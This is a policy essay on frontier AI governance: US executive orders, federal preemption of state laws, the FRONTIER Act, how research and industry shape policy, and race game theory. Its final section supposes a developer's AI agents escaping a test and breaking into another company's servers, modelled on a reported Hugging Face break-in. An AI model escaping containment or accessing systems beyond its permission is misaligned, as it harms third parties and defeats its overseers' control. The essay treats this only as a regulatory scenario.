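On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", which is why CAISI has a new name. Researchers usually reserve the word for AI far more capable than any human, but the federal usage covers all AI. If the British bill to prohibit artificial superintelligence were read that way, it would seem to prohibit all AI, including spam filters. Trump also gave officials 60 days to draft a legal definition. Most Americans may not adopt the term. In a poll cited by Crowell & Moring, 53% preferred "artificial intelligence" and 9% "super intelligence".

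On 4 October, Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy and report on the risks and opportunities of AI within 120 days, or by about 1 February 2027. Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. They are to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies.

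Universities and scientists are not on that list, though researchers could still contribute through a public interest group or the Pentagon's own research staff. They would be one group among many contributors, whereas in California they wrote the report. The California group also had about nine months and published a draft for comment, while the force has four months and has announced no plan to publish a draft. Critics may therefore have no chance to correct mistakes before the report reaches the president.

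### Can Washington override the states?

Congress could preempt the states' laws. Industry groups have asked it to since well before SB 53, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

Trump then tried to discourage state AI laws without going through Congress. In an order of 11 December 2025, he created a Justice Department task force solely to challenge these laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states whose AI laws were "onerous". Some Republicans objected too. Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, said that "an executive order can't block states" (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

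In March 2026, the White House published a four-page framework recommending that Congress set a national standard. The Commerce Department had 90 days to list onerous state laws, but its review was still stalled in May. In July, the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override conflicting state laws such as Colorado's. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no such power.

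DeSantis and EPIC are probably right about the law, but a state may back down before a court decides. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May with a weaker law based on giving people notice. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department had both sued over the original, but no court had ruled. The lawsuits probably discouraged Colorado from keeping the stricter version, though it may have had other reasons for the change.

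### The FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft

The main frontier AI bill in Congress began as part of a 269-page draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released on 4 June. The draft borrowed heavily from the states. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), it included California's safety frameworks and $500 million revenue test, and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk. It went further than any state by requiring licensed independent auditors to check each large developer every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems.

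The draft would also have established CAISI in statute and given it $300 million over three years. At $100 million a year, its budget would be about ten times what it is now and larger than AISI's. CAISI could afford to do far more of its own research and would depend less on what companies tell it.

In return, the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models, while still letting them regulate how people use the models. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

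Obernolte and Trahan later divided the draft into separate bills. They introduced the one on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the main subjects of the laws in California, New York and Illinois. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that in September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote on a combined package in December.

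The bill would also give the government an emergency power to restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe. The developer could then ask for a quick hearing, at which the government would have to justify the order. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), this power would be the only way for a federal body to restrict a frontier model on those grounds. The provision would limit federal power as well as extend it, because officials apparently could no longer use export controls for that purpose.

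On 19 November, after the Democrats had won both chambers in the midterm elections, Trahan proposed changing the federal standard from a maximum to a minimum, so that more protective state laws would remain in force. If Congress required an audit every two years, for instance, Illinois could keep its annual audits. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would require disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build their successors, the danger that Amodei and AISI's directors had described. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes.

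Courts would probably end up deciding which law is more protective, perhaps with expert witnesses on each side. This could be difficult. For example, a federal audit might happen more often than a state one but cover fewer risks.

Besides advising legislators, Anthropic has written its own bill. Politico published the confidential draft on 16 October, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Safety advocates considered it weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under Anthropic's draft, model evaluators would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only after showing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

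It matters who must go to court, because under the FRONTIER Act the government could stop a dangerous model and litigate afterwards, while under Anthropic's draft the model could stay available during the litigation. Anthropic had reason to want this protection after the June export controls. Its experience is useful to legislators, but a company is unlikely to draft the rules that would constrain it most.

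### One rule or several?

Supporters of a single national rule argue that companies cannot easily follow many different state rules. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131, according to a Computer & Communications Industry Association count reported by Broadband Breakfast. The association's president, Matt Schruers, told Keith's panel that some online safety rules conflict because they require companies to verify users' ages but restrict the personal data needed to do so. He said that small businesses suffer most and that some might leave the strictest states.

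This is a good argument about AI laws in general, but it is weaker for frontier laws because the most extensive duties in California and New York apply only to companies large enough to afford lawyers in several states. The laws are also similar enough that one safety framework could probably satisfy most of them.

SB 53 lets California's emergency office accept a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict as the state's, and developers that follow the federal rule then comply with the state's. The legislature also accepted the argument against a patchwork of rules within California, and SB 53 stops cities and counties from adopting their own rules on catastrophic AI risks.

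A better reason for a national rule is that a catastrophe would not be confined to one state. Fiefia, who defends state laws, agrees that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, but he wants states to keep control over matters such as fraud, deepfakes and children's online safety.

Supporters of state laws call the states "laboratories of democracy" that can test rules and give Congress examples to follow. Alan Butler of EPIC added in *The Preemption Fight Goes Far Beyond AI. States Must Persist* (2025) that there was no evidence that AI companies were unable to comply with existing laws. So far state laws have served as examples much as Fiefia hopes, since Congress is considering California's definitions and Illinois enacted a requirement for independent audits after California had dropped one.

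The three state laws can show whether a rule is workable and what it costs, but they provide much less evidence about whether it prevents harm. The same few developers are subject to all three, so nobody can compare companies that have audits with similar companies that don't. If OpenAI became safer after 2028, researchers could not easily tell whether the Illinois audits, the New York deadline or something else was responsible.

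If Congress froze these state laws in early 2027, it would lose most of even this limited evidence before anyone had studied it. California's first yearly summaries of incidents and whistleblower reports are due from January 2027, and Illinois's audits start in 2028. Fiefia criticized the freeze, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". However, several analysts quoted in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) want Congress to act soon. One, Andy Jung of TechFreedom, expects preemption to become harder as more states pass different laws.

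When the new Congress meets in January 2027, Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. Ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 votes, so Trahan will need support from some Republican senators. She will then need the signature of the president, who prefers what he calls "self-policing".

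## How much influence research has, and who influences the research

SB 53 credits the working group that advised Governor Newsom, but few laws name the research behind them. Scholars therefore usually measure the influence of research by counting references to it in other policy documents, such as white papers and government reports. A few have run experiments with officials. Most of this work is not about frontier AI.

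### Counting citations

Many recent counts of how often policy documents cite research rely on Overton, a database launched in 2019 that collects documents written by policymakers or mainly for them. Its software finds text in each document that looks like a reference, picks out details such as the title and year, and checks them against Crossref, a register of academic publications. *Characterising the policy landscape* (Adie, Hart and Shamash, 2026) reports that the database now holds more than 21 million documents.

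*Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (Murat, Fang and colleagues, 2026) examined 17.5 million of these documents and found scholarly references in only 7.7%. Think tanks cited research in 31.0% of their documents, international organisations in 20.9%, and governments, which published most of the documents, in 4.7%.

Governments may use more research than their low figure suggests. Overton's very broad definition of a policy document includes draft bills and parliamentary transcripts, which seldom have footnotes. Murat and colleagues add that officials may consult a study without citing it, and that the software is worse at finding references in Chinese and Japanese documents. Documents about law also cite less research than those about health or the economy, so the method is probably least informative about legislation.

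Overton may also miss some of the most relevant AI papers, because much AI research first appears as preprints (papers that have not yet been peer reviewed), and many of these have no entry in Crossref. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study in which Suh and Byrne found that preprints rose from 5% of the research cited in AI policy documents in 2015 to 40% in 2024.

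Most papers are never cited in a policy document. Overton's *Three things we've learned about policy citations* estimates that 3.9% of articles in one academic index are cited, and 5.8% in another. The share varies by subject, from 47% in development studies to 0.1% in drama and theatre. The measured share also depends on how many policy documents the researchers can search. An earlier study using Altmetric, another tracking service, found that about 1.1% of papers had a policy citation.

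For *How does scientific research influence policymaking?* (2025), Cao, Zhang and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 AI policy documents and more than 1.6 million links between these and research articles. They sorted the links into four types, according to whether an article's impact was direct or indirect and whether there was a reinforcing effect. An impact is indirect when, for example, a ministry cites an OECD report that cites the article. International organisations were important intermediaries. American research supported policy at home and abroad, while research from EU countries mainly served the EU and international organisations.

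Climate policy may work in a similar way. *How relevant is climate change research for climate change policy?* (2022) proposes a chain from scientific assessments through policy briefs and government reports to legislation. Frontier AI already has the first part of such a chain, since the UN panel took the evidence dilemma from the International AI Safety Report. But the dilemma does not appear in the Geneva co-chairs' four areas of agreement.

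An indirect link between a paper and a policy document is very weak evidence of influence, because nearly every paper has one, including most papers that no official has heard of. *Influential scientists shape knowledge flows between science and IGO policy* (Asatani, Iwata and colleagues, 2025) found that international organisations had directly cited only 0.71% of papers published since 2015, but that 93.3% of papers were connected to the organisations' documents through other papers.

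Even a direct citation shows only that somebody put the paper in a document. That person may have added it after the decision, which Weiss would call symbolic use. Tran and colleagues summarise a study by Love of how agencies cited public comments in 854 US federal rules. About two-thirds of these citations came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to protect their rules in court. Agencies may well cite research for the same reason.

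Political parties also use different research. Furnas and colleagues found that American congressional committees and think tanks of opposing parties shared only 5% of the papers they cited. Citation counts don't show whether the two sides reached different conclusions because they read different research, or started with their conclusions and looked for research to support them.

Research can also influence law without being cited. The European Commission's guidelines cite the 2020 scaling-laws paper, so a database such as Overton could detect that link. The criteria for SB 53's yearly review of definitions closely match three tests in the California report, but the law has no footnote for them. Overton would probably miss this link, although it is one of the clearest cases of instrumental use in frontier AI law.

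### Experiments with mayors and officials

An experiment can show causation because researchers decide at random who receives the evidence. *How Research Affects Policy* (Hjort, Moreira and colleagues, 2021) reports two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities.

In the first experiment, 764 officials, mainly mayors, predicted how much an early childhood programme would help children in their own municipality. They held tickets in a lottery for a trip to the United States, and could give some up to learn the result of a real study. On average they gave up tickets worth about $36, and they offered more for large studies than for small ones. Most moved their predictions towards the result, but about a quarter did not change theirs.

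The second experiment tested whether research changes what governments do. Of 1,818 mayors due to attend a convention, Hjort and colleagues randomly invited 881 to a 45-minute session on sending reminder letters to taxpayers. The presenter described several studies in which such letters had led more people to pay. About 38% of the invited mayors came. After 15 to 24 months, 32% of the municipalities whose mayors had not been invited were using reminder letters. Attending the session raised the probability that a municipality used them by ten percentage points.

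This is a substantial effect for a 45-minute session, but most of the invited mayors did not attend. If the session affected only the municipalities whose mayors attended, an invitation raised the probability by a little under four percentage points. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the mayors might have acted because they learned that the letters existed, or because the session made them think about tax. If so, a recommendation with no research behind it might have worked as well.

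Using research to influence a frontier AI law is much harder than using it to persuade mayors to send reminder letters. The letters are cheap, mayors have considerable power to introduce them, and no industry spends millions opposing them. The mayors also heard about the letters from a municipal association they trusted. There are no comparable trials of whether audits make frontier models safer, so a presenter would have less evidence to give legislators. The experiment with American state legislators was about AI, but it measured their interest in the material, not what they did with it.

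Officials who accept evidence can still misread it. *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (Vivalt and Coville, 2023) reports experiments run mainly at World Bank and Inter-American Development Bank workshops. Officials, aid staff and researchers predicted the effects of development programmes, saw study results, then revised their predictions. They responded more to results that were better than expected than to results that were worse. They also paid too little attention to confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is.

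Together, the two biases could lead people to expect an effect almost 10% larger than the evidence justified, and to be too confident about it. Researchers were no less biased than officials. Showing people the number of participants in a study instead of a confidence interval led them to pay more attention to precision.

Politicians may be just as insensitive to uncertainty about AI. Prime Minister Burnham's "tipping point" claim was firmer than the AISI letter he had just quoted. But he may have understood the uncertainty and thought a firmer statement would get more attention. The bias towards good news is harder to apply to AI. It might lead ministers to trust a new safeguard too much, but much of the research they receive warns of risks, and the experiments did not test how people respond to warnings.

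Governments do not always act on evidence, even when they helped produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and colleagues, 2024) followed up 73 trials that American cities had run on small changes to their communications, such as rewording a letter. The cities later adopted 27% of the changes, including 30% of those that had clearly worked and 25% of those that had no effect or a harmful one. That difference is small enough to be chance. Experts had predicted that the cities would adopt 47% of the changes that worked.

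Whether a city was already sending the letter mattered much more than the evidence did. Cities adopted 67% of changes to existing communications but only 12% of new communications. DellaVigna and colleagues attribute this mainly to inertia, since a city that already sends a letter can easily use the better wording. Their 73 trials were enough to detect the large effect of inertia, but may have been too few to detect a moderate effect of the evidence.

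Legislators may also tend to reuse existing rules. California adopted the compute threshold from a federal order that President Trump had already revoked, and the European Commission kept its own threshold after experts had advised changing it. Researchers may therefore have more success proposing an amendment to an existing rule than a new institution, even if the case for the institution is stronger.

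Officials also want more than one thing from a policy. In *Scaling Charitable Incentives*, Sasaki, Ishihara and Kurokawa (2025) tested whether payments or charitable incentives would get people in Japan to walk more. Payments added about 1,000 steps a day, while charitable incentives added none. Local officials and private-sector employees greatly overestimated the effect of the charitable incentives, but officials also valued outcomes other than walking. A minister could similarly accept all of AISI's findings about a model and still decide that access to it matters more.

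### Industry influence

If research can change decisions, companies have a reason to influence the research. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) is based on 17 interviews about industry influence, held in January and February 2024. The interviewees came from government, universities and civil society, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The table shows the number of interviews in which people identified each channel of influence as important.

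| Channel | Interviews (of 17) | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 | Companies steer the debate, for instance towards a race with China |
| Advocacy | 13 | Companies and trade associations lobby legislators |
| Academic capture | 10 | Companies influence research agendas or promote particular researchers |
| Information management | 9 | Companies choose what to reveal about their models |
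| Status | 7 | Officials defer to executives and engineers because of their standing |
| Donations and gifts | 4 | Companies or investors give to politicians |

These are counts of opinions and do not measure how much each channel changes policy. Wei and colleagues also showed interviewees a list of channels before asking which ones mattered, and the list may have prompted some answers. But outsiders can rarely observe a private dinner with a legislator, so interviews may be the best available evidence.

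Wei and colleagues use the term regulatory capture only when industry influence leads to a policy that harms the public interest. Most of the people they interviewed did not think this had happened to American AI policy, although many worried about how much influence industry had. Interviewees were also more afraid of weak rules than of rules designed to keep out competitors. Critics of licensing often emphasise the danger of keeping out competitors, but it came up in only three interviews.

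The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* describes a 2026 study by researchers at four universities. They identified 27 patterns of corporate capture and looked for them in 100 news stories about the negotiations on the EU's AI Act and the AI summits in Britain, South Korea and France. They found 249 cases. Two of the most common patterns were attempts to control the narrative, especially by claiming that regulation stifles innovation, and violations or disputed readings of laws such as copyright and antitrust.

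The 249 cases are a useful catalogue of methods, but they do not show how often the methods succeed. Journalists are more likely to report a conflict than a routine meeting, and four major political events probably attracted an unusual amount of lobbying. One of the researchers acknowledged that they could not show that attempts at capture caused citizens to lose influence. Some of the patterns also depend on judgement, because a company that says a rule will slow innovation may be right or may be trying to mislead officials.

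Tran and colleagues tested whether companies overwhelm regulators with technical evidence by analysing 2,664 public comments on 40 US government consultations about AI. In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited about eight times as many research articles as businesses, which mostly cited websites.

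Tran and colleagues conclude that public comments alone offer little support for the idea of capture through information. They also point out that companies have other advantages, such as lobbying, media coverage and testimony to Congress. Companies that can explain their position to officials in person have less need to cite sources in written comments. The result therefore rules out, or at least makes less likely, one form of industry influence, but it provides little evidence about the others.

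They also checked how often commenters cited their own organisation's work. Universities wrote 40.3% of the research they cited, compared with 15.6% for businesses. However, 64.1% of the businesses' own papers were preprints, a higher proportion than for universities. Citing your own work is reasonable if you know the subject best, but a well-referenced comment can then contain less independent evidence than it appears to.

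### Who pays for the research

Companies can influence evidence before it reaches a regulator. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) cites Abdalla and Abdalla, who found that a large majority of the computer science academics they studied had taken money from large technology companies or worked for them. It compares this with the tobacco industry's funding of health research. Universities also depend on companies for computing power, because few universities can afford as much as frontier research requires.

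*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* adds that industries have historically demanded more evidence to delay regulation. It cites a 2024 paper on evidence-based AI policy by Bommasani and colleagues as an example of industry ties to such demands. The criticism is a fair warning about how companies can use calls for evidence. But Bommasani also helped lead the California report, which recommended disclosure despite the shortage of evidence, so in that case calling for evidence did not lead to inaction.

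A funder can have an effect without changing anybody's mind. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed said that companies can support people who already agree with them. If a company pays for ten researchers who think voluntary testing is enough, each may be sincere, but officials will hear that view more often. The company also influences which questions researchers study. AISI's Alignment Project, which has company backers and mainly technical aims, may be an example.

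Philanthropic foundations raise a similar problem because, although they have no model to sell, they have opinions about which dangers matter most. Donors connected to effective altruism have paid for much of the research on extreme risks, while scholars of discrimination or labour have often had to find other funders. Philanthropic money gives researchers some independence from companies, one of the remedies Wei and colleagues recommend, but it can also make a field dependent on a few foundations with the same priorities.

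Outside funders pay for government staff as well as research. In the United States, the Horizon Institute for Public Service has placed fellows with AI expertise in congressional offices and federal agencies, with funding from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a foundation close to effective altruism. One of Wei's interviewees said that some government posts have no public funding, and that companies can pay for these too. Another thought that technical staff made congressional offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation.

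Advisers funded by companies or foundations could benefit regulation, since a technically informed adviser may notice that a proposed rule would not work. Their influence could also be what a company wanted when it paid for them. How they influence rules probably depends on the funder, because a foundation worried about catastrophe would tend to choose different fellows from a company worried about compliance costs.

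Defenders of these arrangements often point to disclosure rules, such as the EU scientific panel's requirement that members publicly declare relevant interests. Disclosure helps officials decide which claims to check, but most of Wei's interviewees doubted that transparency would be enough. An official who learns that a company paid a researcher still can't tell what the researcher would have concluded without the money.

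A stronger defence is that few people understand frontier models, and many of them work for the developers or used to. One interviewee, a former congressional staffer, described a hearing with experts from a cryptocurrency exchange who mixed "genuinely helpful information" with points that suited the company. A government that excluded such people would lose the helpful information along with the self-serving points. It could rely less on them by paying its own technical staff well, as AISI does, and by giving universities access to computing power.

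Funded researchers also disagree with one another, and sometimes with their funders. Staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft helped write the 2023 paper that proposed binding rules for their own employers. Hooker, at Cohere, criticized the compute thresholds that Heim had defended, and Heim later changed his advice. One of Wei's interviewees recalled asking a group of critics of corporate influence how many had been affiliated with DeepMind, and finding that a large share had. Industry ties do not determine what people think. These disagreements are weaker evidence that industry ties don't determine which questions get studied, because researchers can argue over where to set a threshold while nobody pays for a study of an alternative.

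### The same experts in several forums

A small number of researchers have advised several of the bodies that shape frontier AI rules. The table lists some of the clearest cases.

| Researcher | Research or advocacy | Advisory or official work |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Signed the 2023 letter calling for a pause | Chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel, helped write the EU code, sits on the EU's scientific panel, reviewed the draft California report |
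| Markus Anderljung | Led the 2023 paper on frontier regulation | Helped write the EU code, sits on the EU's scientific panel, reviewed the draft California report |
| Jade Leung | Helped lead the same 2023 paper while at OpenAI | Has served as AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's AI adviser |
| Lennart Heim | Co-wrote a leading defence of compute thresholds | Advised the European Commission on its threshold |

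This overlap has practical advantages. Bengio, for instance, can tell the UN panel what the International AI Safety Report has already covered. But if the UN panel, the EU code and the California report all recommend outside testing, a minister should not count them as three independent opinions.

The overlap also makes it harder to tell whether a government accepted an argument on its merits or because it knew the person making it. Asatani and colleagues examined this in climate research by comparing 2,450 pairs of papers on nearly identical subjects. In each pair, only one paper had an author from a small group whose work international organisations cite heavily. Policy documents cited 50.1% of the papers by this group and 28.1% of the others.

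Asatani and colleagues suggest that close relationships with policymakers may explain the gap. More than a third of the influential climate scientists had written for the IPCC. But the pairs were matched by subject and not necessarily by quality, so the influential scientists may have written better papers. *Which kind of research papers influence policymaking* (Dorta-González, 2025) found that citations from other scholars best predicted policy citations. This fits both explanations, because scholars also tend to cite good work and well-known authors.

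In the same data, influence looked less concentrated in AI than in climate research. The most influential 0.62% of climate modellers accounted for 30% of the papers that international organisations cited, while the same share came from the top 3.5% of researchers in data science and AI. But the data end in 2023, before the UN and EU panels existed, and cover much more than frontier AI, so they cannot show how concentrated advice on frontier AI has become since then.

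Governments could consult a wider group of people by rotating members, as Asatani and colleagues suggest, or by asking critics to review a draft, as California did. The drawback of rotation is that new members need time to learn the subject, and frontier models change quickly.

### Tracing one decision

It would be easier to show that research caused one provision of a law than that it caused the whole law. The three criteria for SB 53's yearly review of definitions are a good candidate.

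Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in January 2025, and the working group published its draft report in March. If the January bill already contained the three criteria, the published report could not have been their source, although members of the group might have spoken to Wiener's staff earlier. If the criteria first appeared after March, the case that they came from the report would be stronger.

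The investigator would next look for other sources of these ideas. The idea of a regular review need not have come from the report, because SB 1047 would already have created a board to update its definition of a covered model. The three criteria are more distinctive, especially the term "external verifiability". The investigator would check whether that term also appeared in letters from companies, campaigners or other researchers.

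The law's public praise for the working group was politically useful to legislators who wanted Newsom's signature, so internal records would be better evidence of the group's influence. An email in which a staff member copied the criteria from the report would nearly settle where the criteria came from. Interviews could then establish whether the staff had planned different criteria, or none, before they read the report.

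It is still hard to know what California would have passed in 2025 without the working group's report. New York offers a rough comparison, since its legislature passed a similar bill before SB 53 became law. If New York's bill had the same broad duties but lacked the three criteria, this would suggest that the report contributed the criteria and that California might have adopted the duties anyway. But New York's legislators could have read the March draft before they voted, so the comparison could understate the report's influence on the duties.

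## Why governments adopt different rules

Governments read much of the same research on frontier AI, and some consult the same researchers. Yet the EU can fine a developer, the UK depends on companies' cooperation, and the US government prefers voluntary commitments. Research can help a government judge what a model might do, but it is much less useful for judging what rival governments will do, how much leverage the government has over foreign developers, or which risks its voters will accept.

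### The incentive to race

Suppose two countries must each choose between restraining frontier AI, for instance by making developers test slowly and carefully, and racing to build it first. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and a higher number is a better result for that country.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
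| **A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B restrains, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraining. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by restraining. A therefore does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true of B. So both race and get 1 each, although each would get 3 if both restrained. Game theorists call this a Prisoner's Dilemma.

A treaty could change the result if inspectors sometimes caught a country that raced and other countries then punished it. Let p be the probability of detection and F the size of the penalty. On average, racing is worth 4 − pF against a country that restrains and 1 − pF against one that races. Restraint is still worth 3 and 0, so it is the better choice either way once pF is greater than 1. A penalty of 5 is enough if inspectors catch more than 20% of violations, but a penalty of 2 requires them to catch more than half. If inspectors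 catch few violations, the penalty must therefore be severe, and few countries could impose a severe penalty on the United States or China.

Racing alone may be less attractive than this, perhaps because a rushed project could easily lose control of its own system. Suppose a lone racer gets 2 instead of 4. A country then does best to restrain if the other restrains (3 against 2) and to race if the other races (1 against 0). This is an assurance game, also called a Stag Hunt. *Escaping the State of Nature* (2019) explains that players in a Stag Hunt refuse to cooperate only out of fear, whereas in a Prisoner's Dilemma they act out of both fear and greed. With these numbers, a country does better by restraining if it thinks the other is more than 50% likely to restrain. Cooperation doesn't require a penalty for racing, but each government needs some reason to trust the other.

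Governments may have different incentives to cooperate in different areas of AI policy. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a collection of game-theory scenarios for testing AI models, treats a capabilities race as a Prisoner's Dilemma, adopting safe practices as a Stag Hunt, and setting standards as a coordination problem. If that is right, rival governments should find it easier to agree on how to report accidents than on how fast to develop AI.

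The United States and China behaved much like this in September 2026. At their summit in Washington, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue on risks and benefits (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel*, 2026). The same weekend, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that it led China by at least a year (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He added that a country in the lead does not open up its technology to the other side.

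After the two leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, Trump announced that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI, but he didn't say what these would be or when negotiations would start, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that both sides wanted a human involved in any major military operation, and that this had nothing to do with their competition for AI supremacy. Four days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries (The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

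Bessent called the American lead the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. A Chinese official could make the same argument for catching up. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) studied a repeated game in which players choose between safe and unsafe development, and found that falling behind led players to choose unsafe development. In any single round, a player gains more from unsafe development whatever the other player does, and two unsafe players gain more than two safe ones. The dilemma arises only because unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything.

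The size of that risk determines whether the players do better by both being safe or both being unsafe. Two players who are always safe expect 59 points each over the whole game. Two who are always unsafe each expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so they do worse only if the chance of disaster is above about 13%. Two governments could therefore agree on all the other numbers but disagree about whether mutual restraint was worthwhile, because one put the chance of disaster at 5% and the other at 30%.

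*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024) drew on role-play exercises and concluded that the best outcomes come from recognising the problem early, building trust over years and eventually agreeing treaties with robust verification. These findings should be treated with caution, because people who play such games for a few hours have less at stake than governments and do not have to explain themselves to voters.

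A bigger weakness of the two-country game is that it treats each country as a single player. It helps explain why the US and China avoid limits on development, but not why California regulates while the federal government races, or why the EU and the UK chose differently. It also leaves out the companies, which race against one another. In September the state legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws asked the leading developers to negotiate a common pace, with independent verification, because the legislators expected AI to advance faster than governments could act (KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026)).

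### Who has the computing power

Most governments are not competing to develop frontier AI. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, institutions in the United States produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, those in China produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. The United States and China accounted for about 88% of these models, and they have 90% of the computing power in the largest known AI clusters. Most other governments, including many in rich countries, lack the technical expertise to assess a frontier model.

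American and Chinese regulators can send inspectors to a developer's offices, but regulators in countries such as Brazil and Britain mostly have to regulate products supplied from abroad, and must consider the risk of losing access to them. The June order that cut foreign users off from Fable 5 made that risk more realistic. In November Trump also said he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States, and announced penalties for those that try. If he carries this out, governments that had hoped to host American computing power will depend even more on remote access.

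Other countries have some bargaining power. The panel points out that ASML, a European company, supplies at least 80% of the world market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC in East Asia has a similar share of the manufacturing. A threat to withhold either would be powerful, but carrying it out would damage one of the government's own most valuable companies and invite retaliation. The threat is therefore more useful for preventing extreme American or Chinese behaviour than for winning an argument about audits. The EU can offer or refuse access to a large market, and the UK has AISI's testers, whose help developers have often wanted. Smaller countries could pool their money, data and computing power, and the panel thinks any newcomer may need to do this to develop AI.

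Dependence can also change which rules a government wants. Open-weight models appeal to a country that worries about losing access, because it can run them on its own computers, where sensitive data stays at home and the producer cannot switch the model off. But this also means that the producer cannot monitor misuse, and users can remove the safeguards. A ministry that fears American export controls may therefore favour the models that are hardest to control, even if it agrees with safety researchers about the danger.

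Unequal power explains what governments can obtain better than what they try to obtain. The EU and the UK both rely heavily on American models, but only the EU has a binding law. Having few frontier developers might make a strict law easier to pass, since foreign companies would bear most of the cost. The difference between the EU and the UK probably owes more to market size and to the British belief that a law would drive developers away.

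### One incident under four sets of rules

Suppose something like the Hugging Face break-in happened again. At noon on Monday 1 March 2027, a large American developer that has signed the EU's Code of Practice learns that its agents escaped from a test and broke into another company's servers. Nobody is hurt. The developer has customers in all four places in the table. For simplicity, assume every deadline runs from the same moment.

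| | Must the developer report it? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| **New York** | Yes, if it counts as a critical safety incident | 72 hours: noon on Thursday 4 March |
| **EU** | Probably, although some lawyers think the AI Act exempts incidents during testing | The Act says "without undue delay"; the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach: Saturday 6 March |
| **California** | Only if the model deceived the developer in a way that clearly makes a catastrophe more likely | 15 days: Tuesday 16 March |
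| **UK** | No frontier AI law requires it | None, though the developer could tell AISI voluntarily |

The developer could not satisfy every government with a single report. New York requires one within three days. The EU's code also asks for the chain of events, the model's part in it, the harm, the people affected, the corrective measures and an analysis of the root cause, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) sets out. The developer may not know the root cause after three days, so the code asks for updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution. A report complete enough to close the European case would therefore arrive much too late for either American state.

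California's officials might not receive a report at all. Summaries of SB 53, such as Jacobs's *California becomes first state to require AI companies to disclose safety protocols*, list autonomous cyberattacks among the incidents companies must report, but the law's narrow definition would probably exclude this one. Britain's pending cyber security bill would require certain victims to report an attack, but not the developer whose agents carried it out.

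The developer's lawyers would have another reason to write separate reports. The European Commission has said that a company does not admit wrongdoing by reporting an incident (act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*). That assurance would not bind a court in San Francisco, where California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in November over the Hugging Face break-in. Bonta relied on general laws against public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. A frank analysis of causes would help the AI Office, but it might later turn up in a Californian lawsuit against the company.

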